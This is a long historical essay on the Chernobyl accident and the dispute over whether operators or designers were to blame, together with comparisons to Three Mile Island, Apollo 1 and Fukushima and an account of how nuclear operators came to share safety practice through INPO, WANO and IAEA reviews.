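The test at Chernobyl was a safety check that the plant should have completed before it commissioned the fourth unit in December 1983. If the plant lost outside electricity, its cooling pumps would need power until diesel generators started. The designers wanted the turbine to supply that power as it slowed down. Earlier trials, beginning in 1982 on the third unit, had not produced usable power for long enough.

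Operators began to reduce power early on 25 April. They kept the reactor at about half power until late that evening at the request of the Kiev grid controller. Soon after midnight, while they were switching control systems, thermal power fell to about 30 megawatts. The test plan required at least 700. Xenon was building up, so the operators withdrew more rods, reached 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test. A later calculation from the plant's recordings gave a reactivity margin of eight rods, but the operators did not have that figure.

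At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps slowed down, but power stayed steady. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button, and three seconds later alarms signaled a rapid rise in power. The displacers had added reactivity at the bottom of the core, the extra heat had turned water to steam, and the steam had added more reactivity. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the cover plate and jammed the rods about halfway down. Two explosions destroyed the reactor within about ten seconds of the scram.

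Experts still disagree about how to divide the blame for Chernobyl between the operators and the designers. But the accident closely resembled the one at Leningrad. In both, power dropped sharply, xenon built up, and the operators withdrew too many rods to compensate.

Foreign engineers identified the rod fault within months of getting the data. Soviet officials released figures in Vienna in August 1986, and some analysts found that steam alone could hardly account for such a fast surge, which led them to the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. With earlier access, foreign engineers would probably have found the same fault sooner. The designers already knew about it, so the benefit would have been to make it harder for them to do nothing.

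### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

American engineers also failed to pass on a warning. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, opened to release pressure and did not close. Cooling water escaped through it, but a misleading gauge reading led the operators to believe there was plenty left, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes one of them worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power and was not damaged.

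Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, realised that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. In February 1978 he urged the firm to tell its customers not to cut back emergency cooling too soon. Another department worried that following his advice might overfill the cooling system. Nobody settled the question, and the firm sent out no new instructions before the next accident.

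That accident happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same designer. A relief valve stuck open, the control panel indicated that it was closed, and the operators again reduced the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, operators who knew about earlier failures of this kind could have stopped the leak and avoided the accident. President Carter's commission on the accident blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to turn the lessons of earlier accidents into clear instructions.

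The American failure resembles Leningrad in that the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach the control room at Three Mile Island, though no border or censor separated the two plants. Mosey gives an American example of people ignoring a warning they had received, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, three months before Chernobyl. Hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and engineers found ten more cases of damage or leaks over the next 22 flights. The booster's manufacturer ignored written concerns from its own technical staff, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

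The United States and the Soviet Union differed more in how they responded to accidents. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island published its findings in 1979. The American regulator tightened its supervision, operators' training changed, and the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to check on one another. After the Leningrad accident, Soviet authorities told the public and the other plants only that a channel had been faulty.

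News of Three Mile Island reached the Soviet Union, but the IAEA's Director General said the Soviet industry had not acted on four of its lessons, which were to train operators better, study operating experience systematically, strengthen technical and managerial staff at the plants, and design controls around the people who use them. A serious review of operating experience would have brought the Leningrad accident to the attention of every RBMK operator, and better-designed controls would have shown the reactivity margin on the control desk.

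The Finns, who ran Soviet-built reactors at Loviisa, made changes after the accident at Three Mile Island. Soviet engineers could perhaps dismiss the accident as irrelevant to the RBMK, which has a different cooling system. Steinberg's commission eventually used the American experience. Its 1991 report quoted Edward Frederick, an operator at Three Mile Island, who wanted engineers to analyse in advance every situation an operator might face.

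Countries with a free press and foreign contacts can also fail to act on warnings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Japan learned too little from either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl before the Fukushima accident of 2011. The plant's owner had repeatedly ignored estimates, some from its own experts, that the sea wall was too low.

### A concealed fire in Moscow

The Soviet authorities also hid accidents from foreigners who might have learned from them. Some news leaked out, but seldom in a form that engineers could use. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* retold a smuggled account of a fire at a Soviet reactor, in which several firefighters died and the crew on duty was drunk. Engineers could not learn from the article what to change at other plants.

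The strongest case that such secrecy led to deaths abroad comes from spaceflight. On 23 March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee, was near the end of a long stay in a low-pressure, oxygen-enriched chamber in Moscow. He cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw it aside. It landed on a hotplate and caught fire, and the flames spread to his clothing. The staff outside needed many minutes to open the door because of the pressure difference, and he died within hours. The Soviet press did not report the accident until 1986.

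On 27 January 1967 three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. Some writers have argued that if NASA had known about Bondarenko, it would have removed the flammable material or changed the hatch, and the three men might have lived.

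American engineers knew by the mid-1960s that oxygen makes fires much worse. The US military had had fires in its own oxygen-rich chambers in 1962, and another in 1965 killed two Navy divers in Washington. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, a senior manager at General Electric, wrote to NASA's Apollo spacecraft manager that the lack of fires on earlier flights was not a good reason to trust pure oxygen. NASA had used pure oxygen in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, and continued to use it after the letter.

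Soviet secrecy kept Bondarenko's death from NASA, and the death of a trainee cosmonaut might have alarmed its managers more than a fire in a diving chamber. But they had discounted American warnings, and the low pressure in Bondarenko's chamber would have given them a reason to discount his death too. Knowing about it would probably have strengthened the case made by people like Paige, but not enough by itself to prevent the Apollo fire.

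## The dispute over what Chernobyl showed

In late August 1986, four months after the accident, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained it in Vienna to more than 500 experts from 62 countries. The delegation's 382-page report mainly blamed the operators but conceded some weaknesses in the design. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, analysts who had read the report described the changes planned for other RBMKs, including longer control rods and more highly enriched fuel. The delegation did not mention that a scram could briefly raise the power, the fault that made longer rods necessary.

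The IAEA's advisers then had about a week to write up the meeting. In their *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), they largely accepted what they had heard. They blamed a "series of wilful violations of procedure", combined with the reactor's behaviour at low power, and traced the root cause to the "human element". They also said the shutdown system was too slow and the design depended too much on its operators.

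The IAEA's advisers had little means of checking the Soviet account. In 1992 they admitted that they had found it plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives. They had also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules that the operators supposedly broke were sensible. Soviet experts had told them that about 100 reactor-years of RBMK operation had produced no precursor of the Chernobyl accident. That claim left out the 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant.

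### The case reopened

By 1989 Nikolai Steinberg was working for the Soviet nuclear regulator. He told Nuclear Engineering International that he had gone to its chairman, Vadim Malyshev, because neither the safety changes at the other RBMKs nor foreign calculations fit the official account of the accident's causes. One of the regulator's own inspectors had also concluded that the designers had broken nuclear safety rules. Malyshev agreed to an investigation but warned that it could have serious political consequences, so the commission would have to use only verified information.

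Steinberg's commission compared the reactor with the safety rules in force when it was designed and when it exploded. It also used data tapes from Chernobyl's computer, which engineers had decoded on a matching computer at the Smolensk plant. Steinberg says the Kurchatov Institute examined 13 scenarios in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, in which the descending rods and the steam together caused the surge. The institute then prepared the report that Legasov gave in Vienna.

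That June, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had also concluded that the designers had made crude errors. Steinberg does not know why foreigners heard a different story, but he assumes that the weapons ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. It is clear, though, that people in Moscow knew the cause before the Vienna meeting and that secrecy kept it from foreign engineers.

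Steinberg's account is also some evidence against the idea that Soviet engineering culture was uniformly bad. Specialists from the weapons ministry produced most of the crucial studies that his commission used, some of them at its request, and colleagues at Obninsk reviewed the commission's work.

### What the advisers withdrew

In 1992 the advisers published a revised account and reprinted Steinberg's report with it. The IAEA's two reports compare as follows:

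| Accusation against the operators in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | Withdrawn. No such ban existed, though there should have been one |
| An operator's mistake let power collapse to 30 megawatts | Withdrawn. Newer Soviet reports found no operator error as such |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Withdrawn. Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
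| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | Mostly withdrawn. They failed to reset one level, but a second level still worked |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | Partly withdrawn. The chief engineer had approved it and it did not affect the accident, but it stayed off for far too long |
| They ran the pumps too hard | Partly withdrawn. They could use all eight pumps, but the flow through some exceeded the limits |
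| They left too few control rods in the core | Stood, although the operators probably did not know the figure |
| They changed the test on the spot | Stood, and the advisers called it the most reprehensible action |

The advisers now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a regulator that could not resist pressure to produce. They wrote that their first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the rod fault. But they did not retract the whole report, and still thought critical actions by the operators had been "most ill judged".

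Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, thought this was still unfair. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he accused the advisers of prosecuting people for breaking rules in documents they themselves had never seen. He also tried to calculate how much the missing rods mattered. The rules required at least 15 and he had 8, so he was 7 short. If all the water turned to steam, reactivity would increase, and a Soviet study had found that a change of 25 rods altered that increase by 0.5 percentage points. Seven rods would therefore account for 0.5 × 7/25 = 0.14 percentage points, when the total increase was already 2.5 to 3 per cent.

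The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how the low margin slowed the shutdown. So few rods were far enough into the core that little neutron absorption could begin at once. The advisers noted that keeping to the 15-rod minimum would not have guaranteed safety either, because the position of the rods mattered as well as their number. They added that with nearly all the rods fully withdrawn, the emergency shutdown would have been inadequate even if the rods had been sound. The violation therefore probably affected the outcome, although nobody had told the operators why the margin was important.

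Dyatlov also said he chose to stay at 200 megawatts because that was enough for the test, and that he had picked 700 himself because he expected to test some steam valves as well. The advisers have the stronger case here. By then the reactor was in a condition nobody had planned for, and whatever the written limits were, the sensible response was to stop and have someone review the change.

### "Safety culture" and how to test it

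The phrase first appeared in the 1986 report, in which the advisers called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating plant. Alongside disciplinary measures, this culture would keep staff aware that any departure from procedure could be dangerous. The idea therefore began partly as a remedy for rule-breaking, though some of the alleged violations had not happened. IAEA (1998) traces the term through a statement of safety principles in 1988 to the fuller definition of 1991. By 1992 the advisers were also applying it to designers, builders, manufacturers and regulators, and concluded that it had been lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

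The broader version fits the evidence better, but it can easily lead to circular reasoning. An investigator can infer a poor safety culture from an accident and then cite that culture as the cause. To avoid this, researchers have to judge the culture from other evidence, ideally before anything goes wrong, and then check whether plants rated poorly have more serious events than similar plants rated well. It would be best to compare plants with the same type of reactor, since differences in hardware could otherwise explain the result.

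One finding from Chernobyl comes close to independent evidence about safety culture. The emergency cooling was off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, because the grid controller had delayed the test. This suggests that the staff took the loss of a vital safety system lightly. The missing cooling had no effect on the explosion, so the investigators did not select it with hindsight as a cause. But nobody has shown that such an attitude was rarer elsewhere. A fair comparison would need the same kind of records from plants in the Soviet Union and abroad that never had an accident.

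The IAEA's 1991 report was meant to help people judge an organisation's safety culture. The agency has since produced a tool for organisations to measure their own progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. Such scores can help a manager, but a plant that assesses itself has a reason to score itself generously.

Silbey (2009), a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more basic criticism in *Taming Prometheus*. She reviewed how writers use the term "safety culture" and found references to it more than four times as common in 2007 as in 2000. Many writers treat culture as a set of attitudes that managers can measure and adjust, in practice usually those of the workers with the least authority. She argues that such talk hides conflicts of interest and differences in power, and makes dangerous technologies look more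 manageable than they are.

Her criticism fits the 1986 report well. Operators went to prison, while the designers, as Dyatlov complained, went almost entirely unpunished. It is less fair to the 1992 report, which held senior managers mainly responsible for safety culture and described a regulator without real power. But even there, the phrase "lack of safety culture" adds little to the specific finding that the designers knew about a dangerous fault and left it in place.

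### The case against Soviet engineering culture

In *Lessons of Chernobyl*, the Russian physicist Kapitza (1993) gave the strongest version of the cultural explanation. He thought the physics of the accident mattered less than the society that produced it. The bomb programme had used Gulag prisoners as builders and taught its managers to disregard human life. Secrecy hid the work from the Americans, but it also kept the scientists under control and protected their bosses from criticism.

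In Kapitza's account, standards then fell as the founders left. The industry chose their successors more for political loyalty than for ability, and the Moscow institute that trained most of them screened out students who questioned authority or had the wrong ethnic background. Universities taught engineers separately from the scientists doing basic research. Engineers often had lower pay and worse housing than the workers they managed. He also blamed a lack of personal contact with foreign scientists, which translated journals could not replace. The result was a system in which "it is better to fail according to the rules than succeed by breaking them".

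Others have been blunter. An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, describes a country that by culture and tradition "places a low value on human life". The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* calls the disaster a direct consequence of Cold War isolation and the resulting lack of safety culture. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, the Soviet authorities classified technical information about Three Mile Island, which would help to explain why their industry learned so little from it. Before his suicide in 1988, Legasov called the accident "the inevitable apotheosis of the economic system", in a passage that appears in a publication from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution.

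Kapitza had seen the system from inside, and his points about secrecy and training are plausible. But he admitted that these influences were hard to measure. He also wrote that the staff had broken "every possible safety rule", although the IAEA's advisers had withdrawn much of that charge a year earlier, so he was partly explaining violations that had not happened.

His best evidence is a comparison within the Soviet Union. When the government handed half of the nuclear stations to the electricity ministry, that ministry received almost none of the experience gained from running submarine and plutonium reactors. He says aircraft and ship builders did share expertise between their military and civilian sides. Those industries belonged to the same society, so if he is right, the way the nuclear ministry organised its secrecy did more damage than any general trait of Soviet engineers.

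### Schmid's objection

Sonja Schmid, the historian who wrote *Producing Power* (2015), a study of the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl, told the East European Film Bulletin that people usually blame the accident on human error, bad design or a corrupt and badly managed system. She thinks all three contributed but none is a sufficient explanation. Operators everywhere make mistakes, and every technology has flaws that people learn to work around. She adds that if the Chernobyl operators did follow their instructions, the people who wrote the instructions made the mistake, which is a more troubling conclusion.

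Her second argument, according to CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, is that Western nuclear industries failed to learn from Chernobyl because the West saw it as the inevitable product of a backward system. In her account, Soviet officials chose their reactors by a rational process with expert advice. Edward Geist, a researcher at the centre, thinks that Russian and Ukrainian nuclear managers became more realistic about the dangers than Western managers because they had lived through the disaster.

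Her first argument applies to almost any accident, and it does not show how much each cause contributed. At Chernobyl the design deserves more than an equal share of the blame, because few other power reactors left their staff so little room for error. The IAEA's advisers thought a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could just as well have started much the same accident without the test, although Dyatlov disputed the burst channel example.

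Her second argument is easier to check, because the American regulator, the NRC, published its conclusions. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, quotes the NRC as concluding that "no immediate changes are needed" in its rules for commercial reactors. The NRC cited strong containment buildings, strict limits on running reactors in unstable states, and emergency plans for the surrounding population. These were real differences, and American plants lacked the RBMK's combination of faults.

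Schmid is right that the industry used Soviet backwardness to reassure the public, but the NRC's engineers did look for lessons in the accident. In 1989 the NRC listed subjects that deserved more attention, including accidents at low power, fires, the protection of sites with several reactors, and the behaviour of badly damaged cores.

Lyman, who directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the United States has forgotten the lessons of Chernobyl. The NRC's 1986 review noted that Soviet designers had ignored some serious accidents, presumably because they thought them too unlikely. They considered only pipe breaks below the reactor credible, so they put no containment around the pipes above it. Since 2018 the NRC has accepted other safety features in place of a conventional containment for some new designs, and in March 2026 it issued a construction permit for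 one of them, the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming. Lyman says the reasoning is little different from that of the Soviet designers.

He is a long-standing critic of the industry, and developers of another new design argue that their fuel can hold in its radioactive material without such a building. Some of the test results needed to judge that claim are still years away. The comparison at least shows that engineers who are not isolated can also rely on a low estimate of probability.

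### Fukushima as a test

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors of American design melted down. Japan was a rich democracy whose engineers had close foreign contacts, so isolation, communism and an unfamiliar type of reactor could not explain the accident.

Schmid noticed that the explanations nevertheless came in the same order as after Chernobyl. Critics first blamed the operators, though this time for following the rules when they should have broken them. Then they blamed the design, which American engineers had raised concerns about in the 1970s, and then a regulator that was too close to the industry. Finally, people in Japan and abroad blamed Japanese culture, saying that "the Japanese always follow the rules". Schmid thinks this explanation was so popular because little else was left to set Japan apart from the West.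 She also thinks it was wrong, since many people at the plant had improvised.

The two cases cast doubt on explanations based on national character. Commentators blamed Soviet operators for ignoring rules and Japanese operators for obeying them, while Kapitza blamed a Soviet habit of obedience. An explanation that fits either behaviour after the event could not have predicted the accident.

The reply is that culture in a narrower sense, that of the company and its regulator, did matter at Fukushima. According to an article from SBS, the Australian broadcaster, later inquiries found weak regulation, no appropriate safety culture, a flood wall that was too low and emergency power supplies unprotected from flooding. These findings can be checked against particular decisions, such as the company ignoring its own experts on the height of the sea wall. They are much closer to what Steinberg's commission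 found in the Soviet Union than either set of national stereotypes is.

The resemblance between Chernobyl and Fukushima supports the institutional explanation, since an open country can also have a regulator too weak or too friendly to insist on repairs. But it does not show that Soviet isolation was harmless. Japanese engineers could read American criticism of their reactors, although the plant's owner still did too little, whereas most Soviet operators could not find out what had happened at Leningrad.

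## How nuclear operators came to share safety practice after 1986

The method that Soviet and foreign operators eventually used to inspect one another's plants came from the United States. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within six months of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* by Wallace (2011), a former utility executive. INPO evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses events and helps plants in difficulty. Every American company that runs or is building a nuclear plant belongs to it and helps fund it.

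Wallace's figures suggest why the companies agreed to this. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years without a major event before the accident at Three Mile Island. Afterwards, the companies cancelled about 100 planned plants, and the country licensed no new ones for 32 years. Falling demand for electricity and high interest rates explain many of the cancellations, but the accident clearly also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The title of Rees's history of the American industry after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position. Each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country, even if another company owned and ran it.

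INPO gave the companies some power over that plant. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, if a plant is slow to act on a finding, INPO refers the finding to a governing body of all the companies' chief executives. INPO also rates each plant on one of four levels, and the rating affects the plant's insurance premiums. A manager who ignores the reviewers may therefore embarrass his chief executive and raise the company's costs.

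In August 2010 INPO's chief executive told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill how American nuclear plants had improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91 per cent and had no automatic shutdowns, and its workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

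INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement, because the NRC tightened its supervision over the same years and companies earn more from plants that keep running. High output is a poor measure of safety. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough*, Davis-Besse ran at 99.7 per cent of capacity in 2001, the year before staff found the hole in its reactor lid. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence, since each shutdown means something has gone wrong.

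### Operators meet in Moscow

Soviet and American reactor engineers had met before 1986, but their governments chose the subjects and the places. Milton Levenson, an American reactor engineer who toured Soviet sites in 1974, recalls one such visit in *Lab-to-Lab* (Levenson and Rofer). At a breeder reactor in Kazakhstan, the visitors had to give up their cameras and close the aeroplane's curtains on the way in. At a site in the Urals, the director told them they could photograph anything except the control room of a small RBMK prototype. Its power control relied on a mirror hanging from a fibre, and a camera flash could have shut the reactor down or made its power surge. This was a real safety problem, but it fell outside the subject of the visit, which was breeder reactors.

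After Chernobyl, Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told Levenson that his country was having trouble getting technical help. Its only American contacts were in the State Department and the Department of Energy, and neither had specialists in the details of reactor safety. Levenson suggested a nonpolitical technical review. Fifteen Soviet specialists, 15 Americans and 15 Europeans visited Chernobyl and Leningrad, then spent a week in discussion at Sochi. Soviet engineers also took up Levenson's idea of a professional society that could meet with foreign ones.

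Levenson still believes that bursting fuel channels set off the explosion, though this is not the accepted explanation. But engineers enlarged the vent that carries steam away from an RBMK core, so that several channels could burst at once without lifting the cover plate.

Power companies formed their own worldwide association to exchange information. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, utility executives met in Paris in October 1987 and set up a steering committee to plan it. In December the committee, under Lord Marshall, head of England's Central Electricity Generating Board, chose the name World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The committee drafted a charter in 1988 that required every member to supply information as well as receive it, and operators met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign it. The timeline gives 144 signatory companies, while The Christian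 Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported 150 operating authorities from 31 countries. The newspaper also listed improving the industry's public image among the association's aims.

WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. One of its first goals was for staff from every Soviet nuclear plant to visit a Western plant, and for Western staff to visit every Soviet one, which took two years. In September 1991 the director of the Moscow centre, Anatoly Kontsevoy, watched an INPO evaluation at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, according to *Flashback Fort Calhoun classroom*, a page by the plant's owner, OPPD. In summer 1992 managers from the Hatch plant in Georgia visited the RBMKs at Smolensk. According to *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange*, the group included Hatch's heads of operations, maintenance,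 training and radiation protection. They did the same jobs as their hosts, so they were likely to ask practical questions that a government delegation would miss.

By 1998 the plants were arranging most exchanges themselves, many between permanently twinned plants. Under the drift explanation, isolated engineers lack this kind of contact. Few visitors could change a plant's habits in two weeks, but their hosts at least learned that other people did the job differently.

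It is harder to credit WANO with opening the Soviet industry to foreigners, because WANO was partly a result of that opening. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was already relaxing censorship and travel restrictions by May 1989, when it hosted the founding meeting. A government still determined to keep foreigners away from its reactors would not have done so.

### Inside a peer review

In February 1992 WANO held the first of eight pilot peer reviews at Paks, a Hungarian plant with four Soviet-designed VVERs, using a method it had adapted from INPO's. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), written after discussions with WANO's staff, describes how the reviews worked a decade later.

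At that time the plant asked for the review. The team had a leader, a deputy and two reviewers for each area. WANO always reviewed at least six areas, among them operations, maintenance and radiation protection, so the smallest team had about 14 people, while a full review of ten areas needed 22. Most team members were on loan from other nuclear plants, and WANO paid only their direct costs.

The visit took about three weeks:

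1. In the first week the team trained together and got to know the plant. WANO's staff had already briefed them on recent events elsewhere.
2. In the second week the reviewers watched people work and talked to them, comparing what they saw with WANO's written objectives. They met every evening or morning as a team, and also checked their facts with the plant's representatives each day.
3. In the third week they sorted their observations into a smaller number of problems and wrote them up. An experienced outsider, the exit representative, joined them to make sure that they agreed on the findings.

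Suppose a reviewer saw a technician walk past an open valve without asking why it was open. The rest of the team would ask "so what?", and the reviewer would have to explain how this could lead to harm. If other reviewers had seen similar things in the control room and the workshop, the team might conclude that staff had stopped questioning the state of their equipment. The team would record this as a fact about the plant and never criticise an individual.

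The leader and the exit representative then spent three to five weeks finishing the report, which the leader presented to the station manager and the company's chief executive. A follow-up visit came a year to 18 months later. After 2011, WANO also began giving the chief executive a confidential number that ranks the plant against the rest of the industry.

Reviewers judge largely by their own experience, a form of tacit knowledge, so they notice things that a checklist would miss but can also mistake a foreign habit for a bad one. Wahlström and colleagues had heard of reviewers who held very strong opinions about a practice only because it was not done that way at home, and WANO trained its teams to watch for this. In an internal review in 1997 and 1998, two former governors interviewed nearly 200 members, governors and staff, some of whom called WANO too American in its approach, according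 to Nuclear Engineering International. So when plants became more alike, some were probably copying American practice, whether or not it was safer.

Another difficulty was that teams often repeated the same observations at later reviews. Wahlström and colleagues suggested that the findings were too abstract to help people in their daily work, or reflected conflicts within the organisation that nobody knew how to resolve. Plants may also have been too busy.

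### Why the reports stay secret

WANO does not publish its reports, though its president, the Russian Vladimir Asmolov, argued in June 2012 that it should. The incoming chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told the journalist Will Dalrymple that this would not happen soon: "People say things differently when they know what they say is public." He also declined to share a review that WANO had just done of its own offices. Peter Prozesky, who became chief executive in 2016, said that regulators already enforce minimum standards, whereas WANO looks for anything that falls short of excellence.

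WANO keeps its reports on particular plants from the public, but it sends warnings about events to every operator. The Soviet weapons ministry hid the cause of the Leningrad accident even from other RBMK operators. Commercial secrecy in the West also kept safety information from the public. The British firm that reviewed the RBMK in 1976 concluded that the Soviet approach to safety was too different from Britain's for the reactor to be worth considering. Levenson saw the report because his institute had good relations with British engineers, but the public did not see it until after Chernobyl.

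At least one case contradicts the argument that candour needs secrecy. In the 1990s Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, commissioned a review of all its nuclear plants, put the full text on its website, and shut several reactors for long periods as a result. But a company that decides to publish criticism of itself has already accepted much of it, and less willing plants might not talk to reviewers if they expected publicity. WANO's secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether its reviews work, because they cannot compare a plant's rating with what happened there afterwards.

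### Inspections and treaties between governments

The IAEA had offered safety reviews since 1982, four years before Chernobyl. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) spends about three weeks at a plant, much like a WANO team, but comes at the government's request and includes staff from foreign regulators. Results often become public, which Wahlström and colleagues thought made the reports rather diplomatic. IAEA staff also summarize the main findings in publications such as *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018*. The teams found things to improve at the best plants and practices worth copying at weak ones. By late 2017 the IAEA had completed nearly 200 missions.

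Another IAEA service, begun in 1989, sends teams to review a country's nuclear regulator. This could in principle have dealt with the main Soviet weakness, but a regulator has to invite the team, and voluntary review tends to reach the organisations least worried about criticism. Switzerland and Finland were among the few countries to invite a team in the first decade, and neither was an obvious case of a weak regulator.

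Governments also made binding agreements. In September 1986, IAEA member states adopted two conventions, one on quickly notifying other countries of an accident that could spread radiation across borders and one on helping each other after an accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, drawn up between 1992 and 1994, came into force in 1996. It commits states to standards for siting, design, operation and regulation. It also directs them to improve existing plants where necessary and to plan the closure of any that they cannot bring up to standard.

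But the convention has no penalties. Each state reports on its own compliance, and the others question its report at regular meetings in Vienna. All the national reports were public for the first time in 2017. The NRC prepared a recent one, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), with INPO for the April 2026 meeting.

| | Who asks for the review | Who reviews | What the public sees | What happens if nobody acts |
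|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO evaluation | INPO, as part of membership | INPO and staff from other plants | Very little | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums |
| WANO peer review | At first the plant; now required of members | Staff from other members' plants | Nothing about individual plants | Follow-up visits, then a confrontation with the company's board |
| OSART mission | The government | Foreign operators and regulators | Often the report or a summary | A follow-up visit |
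| Convention on Nuclear Safety | The treaty itself | Other governments | National reports | Questions at the next meeting |

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked 32 people how well the convention's peer review worked. Thirty said it was very or somewhat effective at getting countries to describe and acknowledge their problems, and 26 said the same about making the reports more accurate. These opinions about reporting don't show whether governments paid to fix the problems.

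### Money, closures and the end of the Soviet Union

Soviet-designed plants were also changing for other reasons, the first of which was the accident itself. By late August 1986, the Soviet authorities had announced the main changes to the RBMK, nearly three years before WANO existed or its exchange visits began. A closed and authoritarian state ordered repairs to the most dangerous faults because a disaster had made them impossible to ignore.

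Regulators took longer to gain strength, and good relations with foreign colleagues evidently did not give Soviet inspectors authority at home. NRC inspectors who worked with their Soviet counterparts around 1989 thought the Soviet regulator was helping to make the country's pressurised-water reactors safer. But its staff at every level said they could not get design weaknesses corrected or influence the design institutes. In August 1989 the government merged the regulator with the committee for mining safety, and the Americans worried that its managers would have less attention for reactors.

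Foreign money dealt with problems that neither visits nor regulators could solve. A visiting manager could point out that a cable room had no fire barrier, but the plant still needed money to install one. In the late 1990s the American programme INSP covered 65 operating Soviet-designed reactors at 21 plants. It listed inadequate fire protection and control electronics in all the main types, even the relatively modern VVER-1000. The newly independent governments had spent millions of dollars on improvements but could not afford everything the plants needed.

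Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, after an agreement with the G7 group of rich countries and the European Commission. To join the European Union, Lithuania had to agree to close its two RBMKs at Ignalina, Slovakia two VVERs at Bohunice, and Bulgaria four VVERs at Kozloduy. The last of these eight reactors closed at the end of 2009. All six VVERs were of the earliest and least protected standard model.

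Closing a country's weakest reactors improves its average safety record even if nobody at the remaining plants changes their behaviour. The closures are better evidence for the influence of institutions than of peer contact, because they depended on governments with something to offer or withhold. They also came too late to explain changes in the early 1990s.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 makes these causes even harder to separate. Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania each needed a national regulator, and the weapons ministry in Moscow lost its power over plants outside Russia. But the collapse also left the industry short of money, which would normally make a plant less safe. Within about three years, contact with foreigners increased, the press became freer and foreign aid arrived. A plant that became safer in 1995 might have done so for any of these reasons.

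The gradual spread of WANO's reviews may offer a way to separate them. WANO had reviewed nearly 40 per cent of its members' sites by the end of 1998, and every commercial plant in the world at least once by the end of 2009. A researcher could compare plants after an early review with similar plants still waiting for one. But the plants reviewed early had volunteered, and managers who volunteer for review may run better plants anyway.

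The published indicators are too general to test whether sharing practice improved safety. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 1998 that WANO's worldwide performance figures had been improving, and Vince Madden, the head of its London office, said that WANO had contributed but was not solely responsible. That is a fair assessment, since the figures also improved in the West, where plants had been in contact for decades.

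Event reports may be better evidence of changing habits. Members sent in about 150 a year in the late 1990s. Regaldo, WANO's chairman, told Dalrymple in 2013 that there had once been several hundred a year and some reactors had never reported anything, but that there were no longer any such "silent units". If he was right, some plants had learned to admit problems they used to keep to themselves. But he was not a neutral source, and a plant can report many trivial events while withholding an embarrassing one.

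### Accidents at well-connected plants

By 2003 WANO had a list of serious events at its members' plants, including one at Paks, where fuel was severely damaged on 10 April that year while a contractor was cleaning it. Paks had hosted the first peer review and had been an active member ever since. Ales John, chairman of the Moscow centre, said the plant had relied too heavily on a well-known contractor and had not supervised the work independently. The cleaning equipment was also inadequately designed.

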